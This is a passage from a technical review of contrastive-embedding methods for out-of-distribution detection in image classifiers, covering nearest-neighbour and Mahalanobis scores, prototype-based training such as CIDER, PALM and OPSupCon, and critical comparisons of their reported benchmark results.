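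An embedding's length is informative, but including it in a Euclidean distance can make detection much worse. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, found that normalising the embeddings reduced the FPR95 of their ImageNet detector by 61 percentage points, to 38.5%. Without normalisation, the detector accepted nearly every outlier and did worse than random scoring.

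Long ID embeddings can lie far from one another even when their directions are similar. Suppose that an ID image of a dog has an embedding of length 10, at 55° from its nearest training image, which also has length 10. The distance between them is 9.2. An OOD image of a fox, with an embedding of length 5 at 60° from the same training image, is only 8.7 away. The fox is closer because its embedding is shorter, even though its direction is less similar. CSI avoids this problem by treating a longer embedding as evidence that an image is ID.

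*Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports a similar problem with Mahalanobis distance, which tends to miss outliers with short embeddings. Normalising the embeddings first makes these outliers detectable and brings the embeddings closer to the Gaussian shape the method assumes. With this change, Mahalanobis distance beat nearest neighbours and cosine similarity in every case the paper considered.

### SSD+ and KNN+

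SSD+ and KNN+ both train the network with SupCon and differ mainly in their detection score. SSD+ uses Mahalanobis distance, and KNN+ uses the distance to the k-th nearest training image. Both normalise the embeddings, so KNN+ ranks images exactly as cosine similarity would.

Sehwag and colleagues introduced SSD for training without labels and used the name SSD+ for the version with SupCon. They group the training embeddings into clusters without using the labels, then measure the distance to the nearest cluster. A single cluster worked best for the final block of the network, so their SSD+ compares every image with one overall mean and one covariance matrix. Sun and colleagues instead describe SSD+ as fitting a Gaussian to each class, so results reported for SSD+ may come from different scores.

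With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 72.1% on SupCon embeddings, up from 55.5% with ordinary supervised training. Sehwag and colleagues' headline figure for SSD+ on this pair is higher, at 78.3%, but they obtained it by training a small classifier on the embeddings and using its highest class probability as the score. The classifier's confidence detected these near outliers better than the Mahalanobis distance did.

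The score can also use a few examples of the outliers, by subtracting the distance to these examples from the distance to the ID data. With five images from each CIFAR-10 class as the examples, the AUROC of the label-free version rose from 69.6% to 78.3% with no retraining of the encoder. This approach requires knowing in advance what kind of outlier will arrive.

KNN+ does not assume that embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution, an assumption that failed for every class when Sun and colleagues tested it statistically. The distance to the k-th neighbour measures density directly because it is small when many training images lie close by. Sun and colleagues prove that thresholding this distance matches an estimated optimal classifier if outliers are equally likely anywhere outside the dense ID regions. Near outliers fit this condition poorly because they concentrate around particular classes.

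They chose k without using the test outliers and settled on 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. The best value depends on how many training images the detector stores. When it stored only 1% of the ImageNet training images, the best k fell from 1,000 to 10.

### Where to take the features, and what they cost

SSD+, KNN+ and CADet take their features from the encoder, before the projection head, while CSI takes them after the head, where the contrastive loss is applied. Sun and colleagues compared both options for KNN+ on ImageNet, and the encoder's output worked better on all four OOD datasets. They attribute this to its larger size (2,048 dimensions instead of 128), which lets it preserve more information.

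At four bytes per number, 512-entry embeddings of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images take about 100 megabytes. The 2,048-entry embeddings of ImageNet's 1.28 million images take about 10.5 gigabytes, but storing only one prototype for each of its thousand classes would take about 8 megabytes.

A detector does not need to store the embedding of every training image. KNN+ had an average FPR95 of 39.2% with a random 1% of ImageNet and 38.5% with the full set. Tack and colleagues reduced storage by grouping the training embeddings into clusters and keeping only the centres. When they kept 1% as many centres as training images, the AUROC of the full CSI detector on single CIFAR-10 classes fell from 94.31% to 94.22%.

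Nearest-neighbour search is fast. Sun and colleagues measured 10.5 milliseconds per ImageNet image when searching the full training set and 7.0 when searching 1% of it. A detector that uses only the highest class probability also took 7.0 milliseconds, and SSD+ took 28.3.

A single covariance matrix for ImageNet embeddings takes about 17 megabytes, but one for each class would take 17 gigabytes, more than the training embeddings. A class may also have too few images to estimate its matrix. A CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images, fewer than the 512 entries of a typical embedding, so its covariance matrix has no inverse. Pooling the classes to estimate one shared matrix solves this problem but risks the errors in the fox example.

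### How much the score matters, and how much the training

Ming and colleagues tested both scores with two training methods, SupCon and their own CIDER, which explicitly pushes class prototypes apart. They used CIFAR-100 as ID and averaged over five far-OOD datasets. Sun and colleagues made similar comparisons between cross-entropy and SupCon on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The average FPR95 (%) was:

| ID dataset | Training | Mahalanobis | k-th neighbour |
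|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | SupCon | 67.16 | 60.22 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIDER | 44.65 | 40.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 37.94 | 29.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | SupCon | 16.52 | 11.07 |
| ImageNet | Cross-entropy | 87.43 | 54.68 |
| ImageNet | SupCon | 63.24 | 38.47 |

On CIFAR-100, switching the score from Mahalanobis distance to nearest-neighbour distance lowered FPR95 by 6.9 points with SupCon and 3.8 with CIDER. Switching the training method from SupCon to CIDER lowered it by 22.5 points with Mahalanobis distance and 19.4 with nearest-neighbour distance. On average, changing the training method lowered FPR95 about four times as much as changing the score.

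With SupCon, the advantage of nearest-neighbour distance over Mahalanobis distance comes almost entirely from one dataset. On LSUN, a collection of scenes, FPR95 was 79.4% with Mahalanobis distance and 49.0% with nearest-neighbour distance. Averaged over the other four datasets, the gap was only 1.1 points, and on SVHN Mahalanobis distance was better by 8 points. CIDER helped on more datasets, but not on Places365, where FPR95 stayed close to 80% for every combination of score and training method.

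The 3.8-point gap for CIDER is also about the size of the variation between training runs. Over three runs with neighbours, its average FPR95 was 44.4%, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points, so the 40.85% in the table comes from a better-than-average run. CIDER's advantage over SupCon is too large for this variation to explain easily.

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024) even found the reverse ranking of the two scores when they reran the comparison in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples via Conditional Distribution Entropy with Optimal Transport*. They trained a smaller network, a ResNet-18, with SupCon on CIFAR-100 and tested it on the same five OOD datasets. SSD+ averaged 51.4% and KNN+ averaged 58.4%. The CIFAR-100 averages are therefore a poor basis for choosing between the two scores.

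The CIFAR-10 results also suggest that training matters more than the score, but the comparison is uneven because Sun and colleagues trained for 500 epochs with SupCon and only 100 with cross-entropy. On ImageNet, the score matters more. Switching to a nearest-neighbour score lowered FPR95 by 24.8 to 32.8 points, while switching to SupCon lowered it by 16.2 to 24.2. Sun and colleagues suggest that the Gaussian assumption becomes less realistic with a thousand classes.

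These tests mostly involve far outliers. For near outliers, a training method that improves one score can worsen another. Feng and colleagues also tested CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, where replacing cross-entropy with SupCon raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 61.9% to 68.0% but lowered that of nearest-neighbour distance from 76.9% to 70.1%.

### Agreement between altered copies

CADet makes 50 randomly cropped and flipped copies of the test image and averages the cosine similarities between them. A network trained without labels has learned to match copies of ID images, so it should match copies of an outlier less well. The score adds the average similarity between these copies and copies of 300 held-out ID images. A weight makes the two averages vary equally across another 2,000 ID images.

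With ImageNet as ID, CADet reached an AUROC of 83.4% on plants from iNaturalist and 82.3% on ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen to be hard for ImageNet detectors. The agreement between copies contributes little to these results, since it averaged 0.972 for ID images, 0.967 for the plants and 0.969 for ImageNet-O. The similarity to held-out images differed more, at 0.321, 0.296 and 0.275 respectively. Agreement is more useful for detecting images altered to fool a classifier, for which it fell to around 0.95.

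The main computational burden is running the network on 50 copies of each test image, although Guille-Escuret and colleagues found that fewer copies may work nearly as well. Storing the 300 reference images takes little memory. The researchers consider the accuracy of their ResNet-50 version too low for practical use.

### Matching a whole batch

Feng and colleagues score a batch of test images together using optimal transport, which matches two collections with the smallest total penalty. Mass starts out equally divided among the training images and must end up equally divided among the test images. The penalty for moving mass between two images is larger the less similar their embeddings are. An additional term encourages the matching to spread the mass out, which also makes the matching faster to compute.

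The score is the entropy of the sources from which a test image receives its mass:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share that comes from training image i. A dog that receives 90% of its mass from one training image and 10% from another has an entropy of 0.33. A fox that receives half from each has an entropy of 0.69. High entropy marks an outlier, because no small group of training images is clearly the best match.

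With SupCon embeddings, CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, this score reached an AUROC of 84.2%, compared with 70.1% for KNN+ and 68.0% for SSD+. Its FPR95 was still 77.0%. The comparison also favours the new score because it uses the entire test set at once, while the other two are computed for each image separately. Its AUROC was lower on smaller batches, but it beat SSD+ when batches had more than 32 images.

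The method needs a batch of test images, so it is unsuitable for a system that must judge each image as it arrives. The result for one image may also depend on how many outliers are in the batch, since a training image matched to one test image is less available to the others. The computation grows with the number of test images times the number of training images. Matching 20,000 test images to 50,000 training images involves a billion pairs, and storing a four-byte value for each pair takes about 4 gigabytes.

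## Class prototypes and the angles between them

SupCon gathers each class into a cluster but leaves little more space between clusters than classification requires. Ming and colleagues argue that OOD detection needs more space, because outliers tend to land between the clusters. A fox shares features with both cats and dogs, so its embedding falls between theirs, and it is near both if the two clusters are close together.

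Suppose the cat and dog prototypes are 60° apart and most pets lie within 25° of their own prototype. A fox halfway between the prototypes is 30° from each, only 5° outside the clusters. If training moves the prototypes 90° apart without loosening the clusters, the fox is 45° from each and 20° outside. CIDER, the training method of Ming and colleagues, therefore combines a loss that tightens the clusters with one that pushes the prototypes apart.

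### A CIDER training step

CIDER keeps one prototype for each class. A training step goes as follows:

1. As in SimCLR, the network turns two altered copies of each image into unit vectors with 128 entries. The batch holds 512 images.
2. Each vector z moves the prototype of its class slightly towards itself.
3. The compactness loss compares every picture with the prototypes, and the dispersion loss compares the prototypes with one another.
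4. The optimiser adjusts the encoder and the head to lower a weighted sum of the two losses.

The update in step 2 is a moving average:

μ ← normalise(αμ + (1 − α)z)

where α sets how much of the old prototype remains. With the default of 0.95, an embedding 40° from its prototype moves the prototype by about 1.9°. Averaging all the training images of a class at every step would be more exact but much slower.

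The optimiser could instead adjust the prototypes directly, as it does the network's weights. Ming and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 and found it worse and less stable. Over three runs, FPR95 averaged 17.7% with directly adjusted prototypes and 12.6% with moving averages.

### The compactness loss

The compactness loss comes from the von Mises-Fisher distribution, the equivalent of a bell curve for directions. For a class with prototype μ, the density at an embedding z is

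p(z) = Z exp(κ μ · z)

μ · z is the cosine of the angle between the unit vectors μ and z, κ sets how tightly the class concentrates around its prototype, and Z is a constant that makes the total probability 1. When κ is 0, all directions are equally likely. Since ‖z − μ‖² = 2 − 2 μ · z, the density is also proportional to exp(−κ‖z − μ‖²/2), which is a Gaussian with variance 1/κ restricted to the sphere.

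If all K classes are equally common and share the same κ, the probability that z belongs to class c is

P(c | z) = exp(μ_c · z/τ) / Σⱼ exp(μⱼ · z/τ), with τ = 1/κ.

The compactness loss is the average negative logarithm of this probability for the correct class. It is a cross-entropy loss with prototypes in place of the classifier's weights. Unlike SupCon, it compares each picture with K prototypes instead of with every other picture in the batch, so it depends less on the batch size.

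The distribution motivates the loss but doesn't describe the trained embeddings well. CIDER uses τ = 0.1, so κ is 10. In 128 dimensions, a distribution with that κ would place a typical image about 85° from its prototype, but CIFAR-10 images end up about 21° away. The loss falls as classification becomes more confident, which favours much tighter clusters than the distribution implies.

The compactness loss also separates the classes, but only up to a point. Suppose that a dog's embedding has a cosine of 0.9 with the dog prototype and 0.3 with the cat prototype. The probability of "dog" is then 1/(1 + e⁻⁶) = 0.9975, and the loss is 0.0025. Reducing the cosine with the cat prototype to 0 would lower the loss to 0.0001. This is a tiny improvement in the loss, even though the extra separation would leave more room between the prototypes for a fox's embedding.

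### The dispersion loss

The dispersion loss rewards that extra separation directly:

L = (1/K) Σᵢ log [ (1/(K − 1)) Σⱼ exp(μᵢ · μⱼ/τ) ]

where j runs over all classes except i. The exponential gives most weight to the closest pairs. For example, let the cosine between the cat and dog prototypes be 0.5, and let a truck prototype be at right angles to both. In the sum for cats, the dog contributes e⁵ ≈ 148 and the truck contributes 1, so the loss pushes the cats almost entirely away from the dogs. If the cosine between cats and dogs falls to 0.2, the loss drops from 2.88 to 0.96.

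The prototypes are moving averages of embeddings, so the dispersion loss moves them only indirectly. It updates the network through the embeddings that have just entered the averages, and the prototypes shift as the embeddings change. CIDER adds twice the compactness loss to the dispersion loss, which makes the two terms similar in size when training starts.

### How far apart the classes can be

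The prototypes cannot all point away from one another. The squared length of their sum is never negative, so

0 ≤ ‖Σᵢ μᵢ‖² = K + Σᵢ Σⱼ μᵢ · μⱼ

where j again runs over all classes except i. The double sum has K(K − 1) terms, so the average cosine between two prototypes is at least −1/(K − 1), the value in SupCon's ideal arrangement. The corresponding angle is 96.4° for ten classes and 90.6° for a hundred, barely more than a right angle.

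Ming and colleagues measured how close trained networks come to this limit on CIFAR-10. They also measured ID-OOD separability, which is how much further outliers lie from the nearest prototype than ID images do. The results, in degrees, were:

| Training | Between prototypes | ID image to its own prototype | Separability, five OOD sets | Separability, CIFAR-100 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 67.2 | 24.5 | 12.0 | 7.1 |
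| SupCon | 75.5 | 22.1 | 29.9 | 23.9 |
| CIDER | 87.5 | 21.4 | 42.5 | 31.4 |

The angle between prototypes is 12.0° wider with CIDER than with SupCon, and separability is 12.7° greater, while the clusters are only 0.7° tighter. This fits the claim that wider angles between classes make outliers easier to detect.

The separability figures are differences between two angles, although Ming and colleagues also describe the 29.9° as the average angular distance between ID and OOD data. Their printed formula has the opposite sign because it subtracts the average ID cosine from the average OOD cosine. If the average cosine were 0.93 for ID data and 0.44 for OOD data, the formula would give −0.49, and better separation would make it more negative. Converting each cosine to an angle before subtracting gives 63.9° − 21.6° = 42.3°, which is positive and grows as separation improves.

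A typical outlier lies about 64° from the nearest CIDER prototype (21.4° + 42.5°), farther than the midpoint between two prototypes, which would be only 44° from each. The example of a fox halfway between two classes is therefore too simple. An outlier can lie further out if it resembles several classes equally or has features that none of them have.

If outliers pointed in random directions, spreading the classes out would bring almost no benefit. A bound in *LoFT* (2025) puts the chance that a random direction in 128 dimensions falls within 60° of a given prototype at no more than about one in nine million.

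Greater average separability may not improve detection much. On CIFAR-10, where Ming and colleagues made these measurements, CIDER's average AUROC over five far-OOD datasets was 97.3%, compared with 97.4% for SSD+. Its FPR95 was slightly better, at 13.0% compared with 14.6%. Outliers that lie 30° further from the class prototypes than ID images do are mostly easy to detect, so moving them further corrects few errors. CIDER's large improvement over SupCon is on CIFAR-100.

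### Which of the two losses helps

Ming and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 with each loss alone and with both. One of the OOD datasets, iSUN, is another collection of scenes. The AUROC for each OOD dataset and the accuracy on the known classes (%) were:

| Loss | Places365 | LSUN | iSUN | Textures | SVHN | Average | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compactness only | 79.63 | 85.75 | 84.45 | 87.21 | 91.33 | 85.67 | 75.25 |
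| Dispersion only | 54.76 | 69.81 | 54.99 | 44.26 | 46.48 | 54.06 | 1.99 |
| Both | 74.87 | 92.79 | 88.94 | 92.26 | 97.83 | 89.34 | 76.05 |

Dispersion alone fails because it doesn't tie an image to the prototype of its class. Compactness alone is about as good as KNN+, which averages 86.14% on the same datasets. Adding dispersion raises the average by 3.67 points but hardly changes classification accuracy, so the extra space between classes matters more for detecting outliers than for classification.

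On Places365, however, adding the dispersion loss lowered AUROC by 4.76 points. Its scenes are easy to confuse with the ID data, which includes classes such as forest and sea. Wider angles between the known classes do not help if the network places an unfamiliar forest scene inside the forest cluster.

### Several prototypes per class

A single prototype suits a class whose members look alike, but a dog class that includes pugs and huskies may be too varied to form one tight cluster. In *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Gong and colleagues (2024) found that CIDER leaves the embeddings of some ID images nearly at right angles to their own class prototype. Their method, PALM, gives each class six prototypes, so different breeds can cluster around different prototypes.

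For each image, PALM divides a weight among the prototypes of its class. More similar prototypes receive more weight, but the procedure also balances the weights so that all six prototypes remain in use. PALM then discards the smallest weight. The loss for an image of class c is

ℓ = −log [ Σₖ w_ck exp(p_ck · z/τ) / Σⱼ Σₖ wⱼₖ exp(pⱼₖ · z/τ) ]

where pⱼₖ is the k-th prototype of class j and wⱼₖ is its weight. With one prototype per class and all weights equal to 1, this is the compactness loss. A second loss draws prototypes of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart, which keeps the pugs closer to the huskies than to the cats.

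With CIFAR-100 as ID and the same nearest-neighbour score, PALM had an average FPR95 of 30.2% on the five far-OOD datasets, compared with 40.9% for CIDER. Using Mahalanobis distance instead lowered PALM's FPR95 to 28.0%, so most of its advantage comes from training. PALM also avoids CIDER's drop in performance on Places365, with an AUROC of 82.3% using the nearest-neighbour score.

Lu and colleagues report that using one prototype per class gave the worst results and that performance improved as they added more. They also show that ID images lie closer to their nearest prototype with PALM than with CIDER. That comparison is weaker evidence of tighter clusters, since an image will usually be closer to the nearest of six prototypes than to a single one.

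### Adapting the number of prototypes

PALM gives every class the same number of prototypes, even though some classes, such as apples, vary much less than others. Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that this can make prototypes of different classes collide. In their own PALM network, 55 of the 600 prototypes had a cosine above 0.99 with a prototype of another class. Most of these collisions were between classes that look alike, such as leopards and tigers or roses and tulips.

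The APEX method chooses the number of prototypes for each class before training. It fits Gaussian mixtures with different numbers of components to each class's DINOv2 features, then picks the number that best balances closeness of fit against the number of parameters. After training, APEX also adjusts the Mahalanobis distance to each class according to how compact and well separated the class's prototypes are.

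APEX removed all collisions under this definition, but the closest prototypes of different classes still had a cosine of 0.987, an angle of about 9°. The adaptive numbers lowered average FPR95 from 33.4% to 30.1%, and the adjusted score lowered it to 29.3%. When Peng, Zhou and colleagues shuffled the chosen numbers among the classes, FPR95 was 30.8%. So most of the gain did not depend on giving each class the right number, and the remaining 0.7 points are smaller than the variation between runs.

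Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?*, let the number of prototypes change during training. Their method, PID, splits a prototype in two when its images vary more than twice as much as the average for the class. Later, it removes prototypes that lie too close to another class relative to their distance from their own class. On CIFAR-100, the total number of prototypes rose to 726 and then fell to 168, an average of fewer than two per class.

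PID's average FPR95 was 25.3%, but the result depends heavily on the splitting threshold. Changing it from 2.0 times the class average to 1.9 or 2.1 raised FPR95 to 36.7% or 38.6%, respectively. A user without suitable outliers to test on would struggle to find the right value.

These improvements on far outliers do not carry over to CIFAR-10, the usual near-OOD set for CIFAR-100. Results from Peng, Yu and colleagues show the opposite trend (AUROC, %):

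| Method | Five far-OOD sets | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 75.3 | 76.3 |
| SSD+ | 85.9 | 73.7 |
| KNN+ | 86.1 | 75.9 |
| CIDER | 87.2 | 73.3 |
| PALM | 92.5 | 70.2 |
| PID | 93.9 | 67.7 |

PID, the best method on far outliers, is the worst on CIFAR-10, where the simplest detector performs best. PID has the best average on a wider group of near-OOD datasets, at 80.0%, but one set of resized ImageNet images, on which it reaches 96.0%, raises that average considerably. It reaches only 80.4% on a version of ImageNet that was resized differently, so it may be responding partly to traces of the resizing.

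### Prototypes fixed before training

CIDER's prototypes move throughout training and may never be as far apart as possible. *Provable Discriminative Hyperspherical Embedding for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by choosing the prototypes before training. *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) traces the older idea of maximally separated prototypes to hyperspherical prototype networks.

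DHE, the method of Zou and colleagues, starts with the average embedding of each class. It then adjusts these averages to minimise a loss that penalises the squared difference between each pair's cosine and −1/(K − 1). At the minimum, every pair of classes is equally far apart. DHE then freezes these prototypes and trains the network with essentially CIDER's compactness loss.

To justify the wide spacing, Zou and colleagues present a theorem that the false positive rate is proportional to the average distance within classes divided by the average distance between classes. Neither distance depends on the outliers, so the theorem can hold only under assumptions about where outliers fall.

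The clearest benefit of fixed prototypes is speed. One pass through CIFAR-100 took 50 seconds with DHE and 131 seconds with CIDER. The evidence for better detection is less clear, because Zou and colleagues compare DHE with a CIDER result worse than the one Ming and colleagues published. APEX and PID have the same problem with PALM. All the figures below are average FPR95 (%) on the same five far-OOD datasets:

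| New method | Its result | Compared with | Result in the new paper | Original result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHE | 43.5 | CIDER | 48.9 | 40.9 |
| APEX | 29.3 | PALM | 33.4 | 28.0 |
| PID | 25.3 | PALM | 33.4 | 28.0 |

Only PID beats the original result of the method it was meant to improve. Reruns under the same conditions can make a comparison fairer, and CIDER's results vary considerably between runs. But differences this large make the rankings of DHE and APEX uncertain.

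### Should similar classes stay closer together?

With equal spacing, the angle between the leopard and tiger prototypes is the same as between leopard and rose. To put leopards and tigers at right angles, the network has to turn small differences between images into large differences in direction. It might then place an unfamiliar big cat well inside one of the two clusters instead of between them.

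Feng, Jin and Wang (2024), in *CASE*, make the related objection that fixed prototypes cannot adapt to how similar the classes look. Their method lets the optimiser move the class centres and adds a loss to keep them apart. On CIFAR-100, its average FPR95 over nine OOD datasets was 47.3%, compared with 52.5% for CESED, an earlier method with fixed, evenly spaced centres.

Their ablation suggests a different explanation, however. Without the loss that separates the centres, CASE had an FPR95 of 52.6%, almost the same as CESED. Letting the centres move therefore brought no visible advantage unless training also pushed them apart.

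Kasarla, van Spengler and Mettes (2025), in *Balanced Hyperbolic Embeddings Are Natural Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, deliberately keep related classes close. They replace the sphere with hyperbolic space, which they represent as the inside of a ball of radius 1. The distance between two points x and y is

d(x, y) = arcosh [ 1 + 2‖x − y‖² / ((1 − ‖x‖²)(1 − ‖y‖²)) ]

Distances grow rapidly near the edge. A point halfway to the edge is at distance 1.1 from the centre, while a point 99% of the way is at distance 5.3. This leaves enough room near the edge for the many branches of a family tree, with general categories nearer the centre.

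The method first places the prototypes so that their distances match the number of steps between classes in such a tree. In CIFAR-100, leopards and tigers are two steps apart, through the group of large carnivores, while leopards and roses are four steps apart, through the root. An additional loss keeps all classes at the same level equally far from the centre, so that small branches do not drift inwards. The network then trains with the prototypes fixed, and outliers should land between clusters or near the centre.

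Kasarla and colleagues compared their method with CIDER and PALM, using the nearest-neighbour score for all three and CIFAR-100 as ID (%):

| Method | FPR95 | AUROC | Near-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDER | 43.2 | 86.2 | 75.4 |
| PALM | 38.3 | 87.8 | 79.0 |
| Hyperbolic prototypes | 35.8 | 89.5 | 78.5 |

The near-OOD average covers CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. PALM did better than CIDER on this average, so its disadvantage on CIFAR-10 in the earlier table may not hold for near outliers in general. The hyperbolic prototypes did not improve on PALM here, and they made little difference compared with an ordinary network. The ordinary network scored 78.5% with the nearest-neighbour score, and a hyperbolic network trained under the same conditions scored 78.8%.

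The benefit was larger when the outliers were closely related to the known classes. Kasarla and colleagues trained on half of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other half as outliers. Averaged over five such splits, AUROC rose from 77.8% for an ordinary network to 82.6%, and FPR95 fell from 59.8% to 54.2%. The network also assigned outliers to more closely related known classes, at an average tree distance of 2.3 instead of 3.3.

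Some of this improvement could come from hyperbolic space rather than the tree, since the ordinary network used neither. A more direct test of spacing compared tree-based prototypes with equally spaced ones, both in hyperbolic space. The equally spaced prototypes lowered FPR95 for four of five detection scores relative to ordinary training, and the tree-based prototypes improved the results further. Equal spacing therefore seems better than leaving the angles to ordinary training, but it loses some of the benefit of knowing which classes are related.

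## Pushing known outliers away

CIDER and its successors widen the space between the known classes, but their training does nothing to place an outlier, such as a fox, in that space. If auxiliary outliers are available, a loss can move them there by lowering their cosine similarity to the ID embeddings. Outlier exposure also uses such images, but its extra loss acts on the class probabilities. OPSupCon, introduced in *OOD Aware Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Seifi, Chumerin and colleagues, 2023), acts on the embeddings instead.

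### The four terms of OPSupCon

Training begins with 500 epochs of SupCon on ID images alone. For another 50 epochs, each batch also contains outliers, and the network minimises

L = L_SupCon + γ L_head + α (L_proto + L_enc)

with γ = 1 and α = 0.1. All vectors have length 1, so every dot product is a cosine. The terms work as follows:

1. L_SupCon is the ordinary SupCon loss on the ID images, using the output of the projection head.
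2. L_head pushes outliers away from ID images. For an outlier whose head output is o, it equals log Σᵢ exp(o · zᵢ/τ), where i runs over the ID images in the batch.
3. L_proto trains the prototypes. For an ID image of class c whose encoder output is f, it equals −f · μ_c.
4. L_enc pushes outliers away from the prototypes. For an outlier whose encoder output is g, it equals (1/K) log Σₖ exp(g · μₖ/τ), where k runs over the K classes.

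L_head is the second part of the SupCon loss, with an outlier as the anchor. It omits the first part, which pulls an anchor towards its positives, because an outlier has no positives.

L_proto is lowest when each prototype points along the average embedding of its class. L_proto alone would also allow all image embeddings and prototypes to point in the same direction. SupCon prevents this by keeping the classes apart.

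With ten classes, the factors α and 1/K give L_enc a weight of only 0.01, compared with 1 for L_head.

At test time, OPSupCon applies the prototype score to the encoder's output.

### The force on one outlier

As with the negatives in SimCLR, each ID image pushes the outlier away with a strength equal to its share of the sum in L_head, divided by τ. The shares add up to 1, so the strengths add up to 1/τ.

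Suppose the batch contains two ID images, a dog with a cosine of 0.6 to the outlier and a cat with a cosine of 0.1, and τ = 0.1. The exponentials are e⁶ = 403.4 and e¹ = 2.7, so the dog's share of their sum is 403.4/406.1, or 99.3%. Dividing each share by τ gives a push of 9.93 from the dog image and 0.07 from the cat image.

The outlier's embedding has a fixed length, so only the sideways part of each push can turn it. This part is proportional to the sine of the angle between the two embeddings, and the sine is 0.80 for the dog and 0.995 for the cat. The sideways pushes are therefore 7.95 and 0.07, and the dog still contributes over 99% of the total.

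The loss thus concentrates on the ID image most similar to the outlier. This suits the score, which also depends on the largest cosine. However, the sideways push weakens when an outlier is very close to an ID image, falling to 9% of its full strength at an angle of 5 degrees.

The same loss also pushes the dog away from the outlier. SupCon counteracts this by pulling the dog towards the other dogs.

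### Where an outlier settles

Moving an outlier away from one known class can bring it closer to another, because the classes already point in different directions.

Suppose that the K prototypes sum to zero, as they do in SupCon's ideal arrangement, and let cₖ be the cosine between the outlier and prototype k. The cosines then also sum to zero. The average of several exponentials is never less than the exponential of their average exponent, so

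(1/K) Σₖ exp(cₖ/τ) ≥ exp( (1/K) Σₖ cₖ/τ ) = exp(0) = 1.

Hence log Σₖ exp(cₖ/τ) is at least log K, with equality only when all the cosines are equal. Since the cosines sum to zero, each must then be 0, so at the minimum the outlier is at right angles to every prototype.

Suppose the prototypes for three classes, cats, dogs and trucks, are spaced evenly around the equator of a globe. The point opposite the cat prototype lies midway between the other two, with a cosine of 0.5 to each. With τ = 0.1, the logarithm of the sum is 5.69 at that point and log 3 ≈ 1.10 at either pole, which is at right angles to all three prototypes.

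Trained embeddings have far more dimensions than a globe. Ten prototypes that sum to zero span at most nine dimensions, and the encoder output of a ResNet-18 has 512, which leaves a space of at least 503 dimensions at right angles to all the prototypes. The loss is equally low for outliers in any direction within this space.

In practice, prototypes rarely sum to zero. If they share a common direction, the loss falls further when an outlier's features point more than 90 degrees away from it. This can't happen at the output of a standard ResNet encoder, which has no negative entries, so no two images can be more than 90 degrees apart. The projection head can output negative entries, so larger angles are possible there.

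### Why outliers do not attract one another

A simpler design would treat the outliers as one extra class and train SupCon as usual. SupCon would then pull together the embeddings of photographs that have little in common, such as cracked mud and striped cloth. The network might do this most easily by learning a feature specific to the auxiliary set, such as a repeating pattern. A photograph of a fox lacks that feature, so its embedding would not necessarily land among the outliers.

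Seifi and colleagues expected better generalisation from leaving the outliers free, but they did not test the alternative. Lunardi, Banabila and colleagues ran a related comparison in *Contrastive Representation Modeling for Anomaly Detection* (2025). They trained on a single normal class and used copies of its images rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees as outliers. Detection was better when each rotation had its own label than when all rotated images shared one.

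FIRM pushes outliers away from each other, whereas OPSupCon leaves the similarities among them alone. In FIRM, the positives of a normal image are its other altered copy and all the other normal images. An outlier's only positive is its own other altered copy, and every other outlier is a negative.

Removing the attraction does not guarantee that outliers stay spread out. When Seifi and colleagues plotted OPSupCon's embeddings in two dimensions, the training outliers formed a separate cluster. Such plots distort distances, but the result is plausible because one shared feature may be enough to move all the outliers away from the known classes.

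### How much the outliers improve OPSupCon

Seifi and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and Textures as auxiliary outliers. They compared OPSupCon with energy fine-tuning, an earlier method that also trains on auxiliary outliers. Energy fine-tuning lowers log Σ exp(class score) for outliers and raises it for ID images, until each passes a threshold. L_enc lowers almost the same quantity but needs no threshold, because cosines cannot fall below −1.

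They tested on ten OOD datasets, one of which was Textures. The average FPR95 (%) was as follows, with the averages without Textures recalculated from their results:

| Training | ResNet-18, all ten | ResNet-18, without Textures | ResNet-50, all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 23.0 | 22.8 | 16.4 |
| Cross-entropy, then energy fine-tuning | 16.6 | 17.6 | 11.8 |
| SupCon with prototypes | 14.5 | 14.5 | 12.9 |
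| SupCon with prototypes, then energy fine-tuning | 25.0 | 27.4 | 11.6 |
| OPSupCon | 12.0 | 12.8 | 11.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from replacing cross-entropy with SupCon and prototypes, which lowers FPR95 by 8.5 points with the ResNet-18. Adding outliers to the training lowers it by another 2.5 points, or about 1.8 if Textures is excluded from the test sets.

Seifi and colleagues used Textures for both training and testing but do not say which splits they used, so some images may appear in both. Even with separate images, the test would measure how well the model detects a kind of outlier it saw in training. FPR95 on Textures fell from 14.1% to 5.0%, the largest drop among the ten datasets.

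The outliers also helped on some very different images. FPR95 fell from 27.0% to 21.2% on Places365, from 31.0% to 25.8% on Tiny ImageNet, and from 41.0% to 36.0% on CIFAR-100. But it rose from 6.4% to 9.5% on resized LSUN scenes, from 6.3% to 7.7% on iSUN, and from 1.6% to 2.8% on the handwritten digits of MNIST.

In an ablation, fine-tuning with SupCon and L_proto gave an average FPR95 of 14.46%. Adding L_head lowered it to 12.45%, and adding L_enc lowered it to 12.01%. The small effect of L_enc is consistent with its small weight.

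These differences are hard to interpret without repeated runs, which Seifi and colleagues do not report. The choice of score has an effect of similar size. Scoring the same OPSupCon network by its highest class probability raised the average from 12.0% to 14.1%, which would cancel most of the gain from the outliers.

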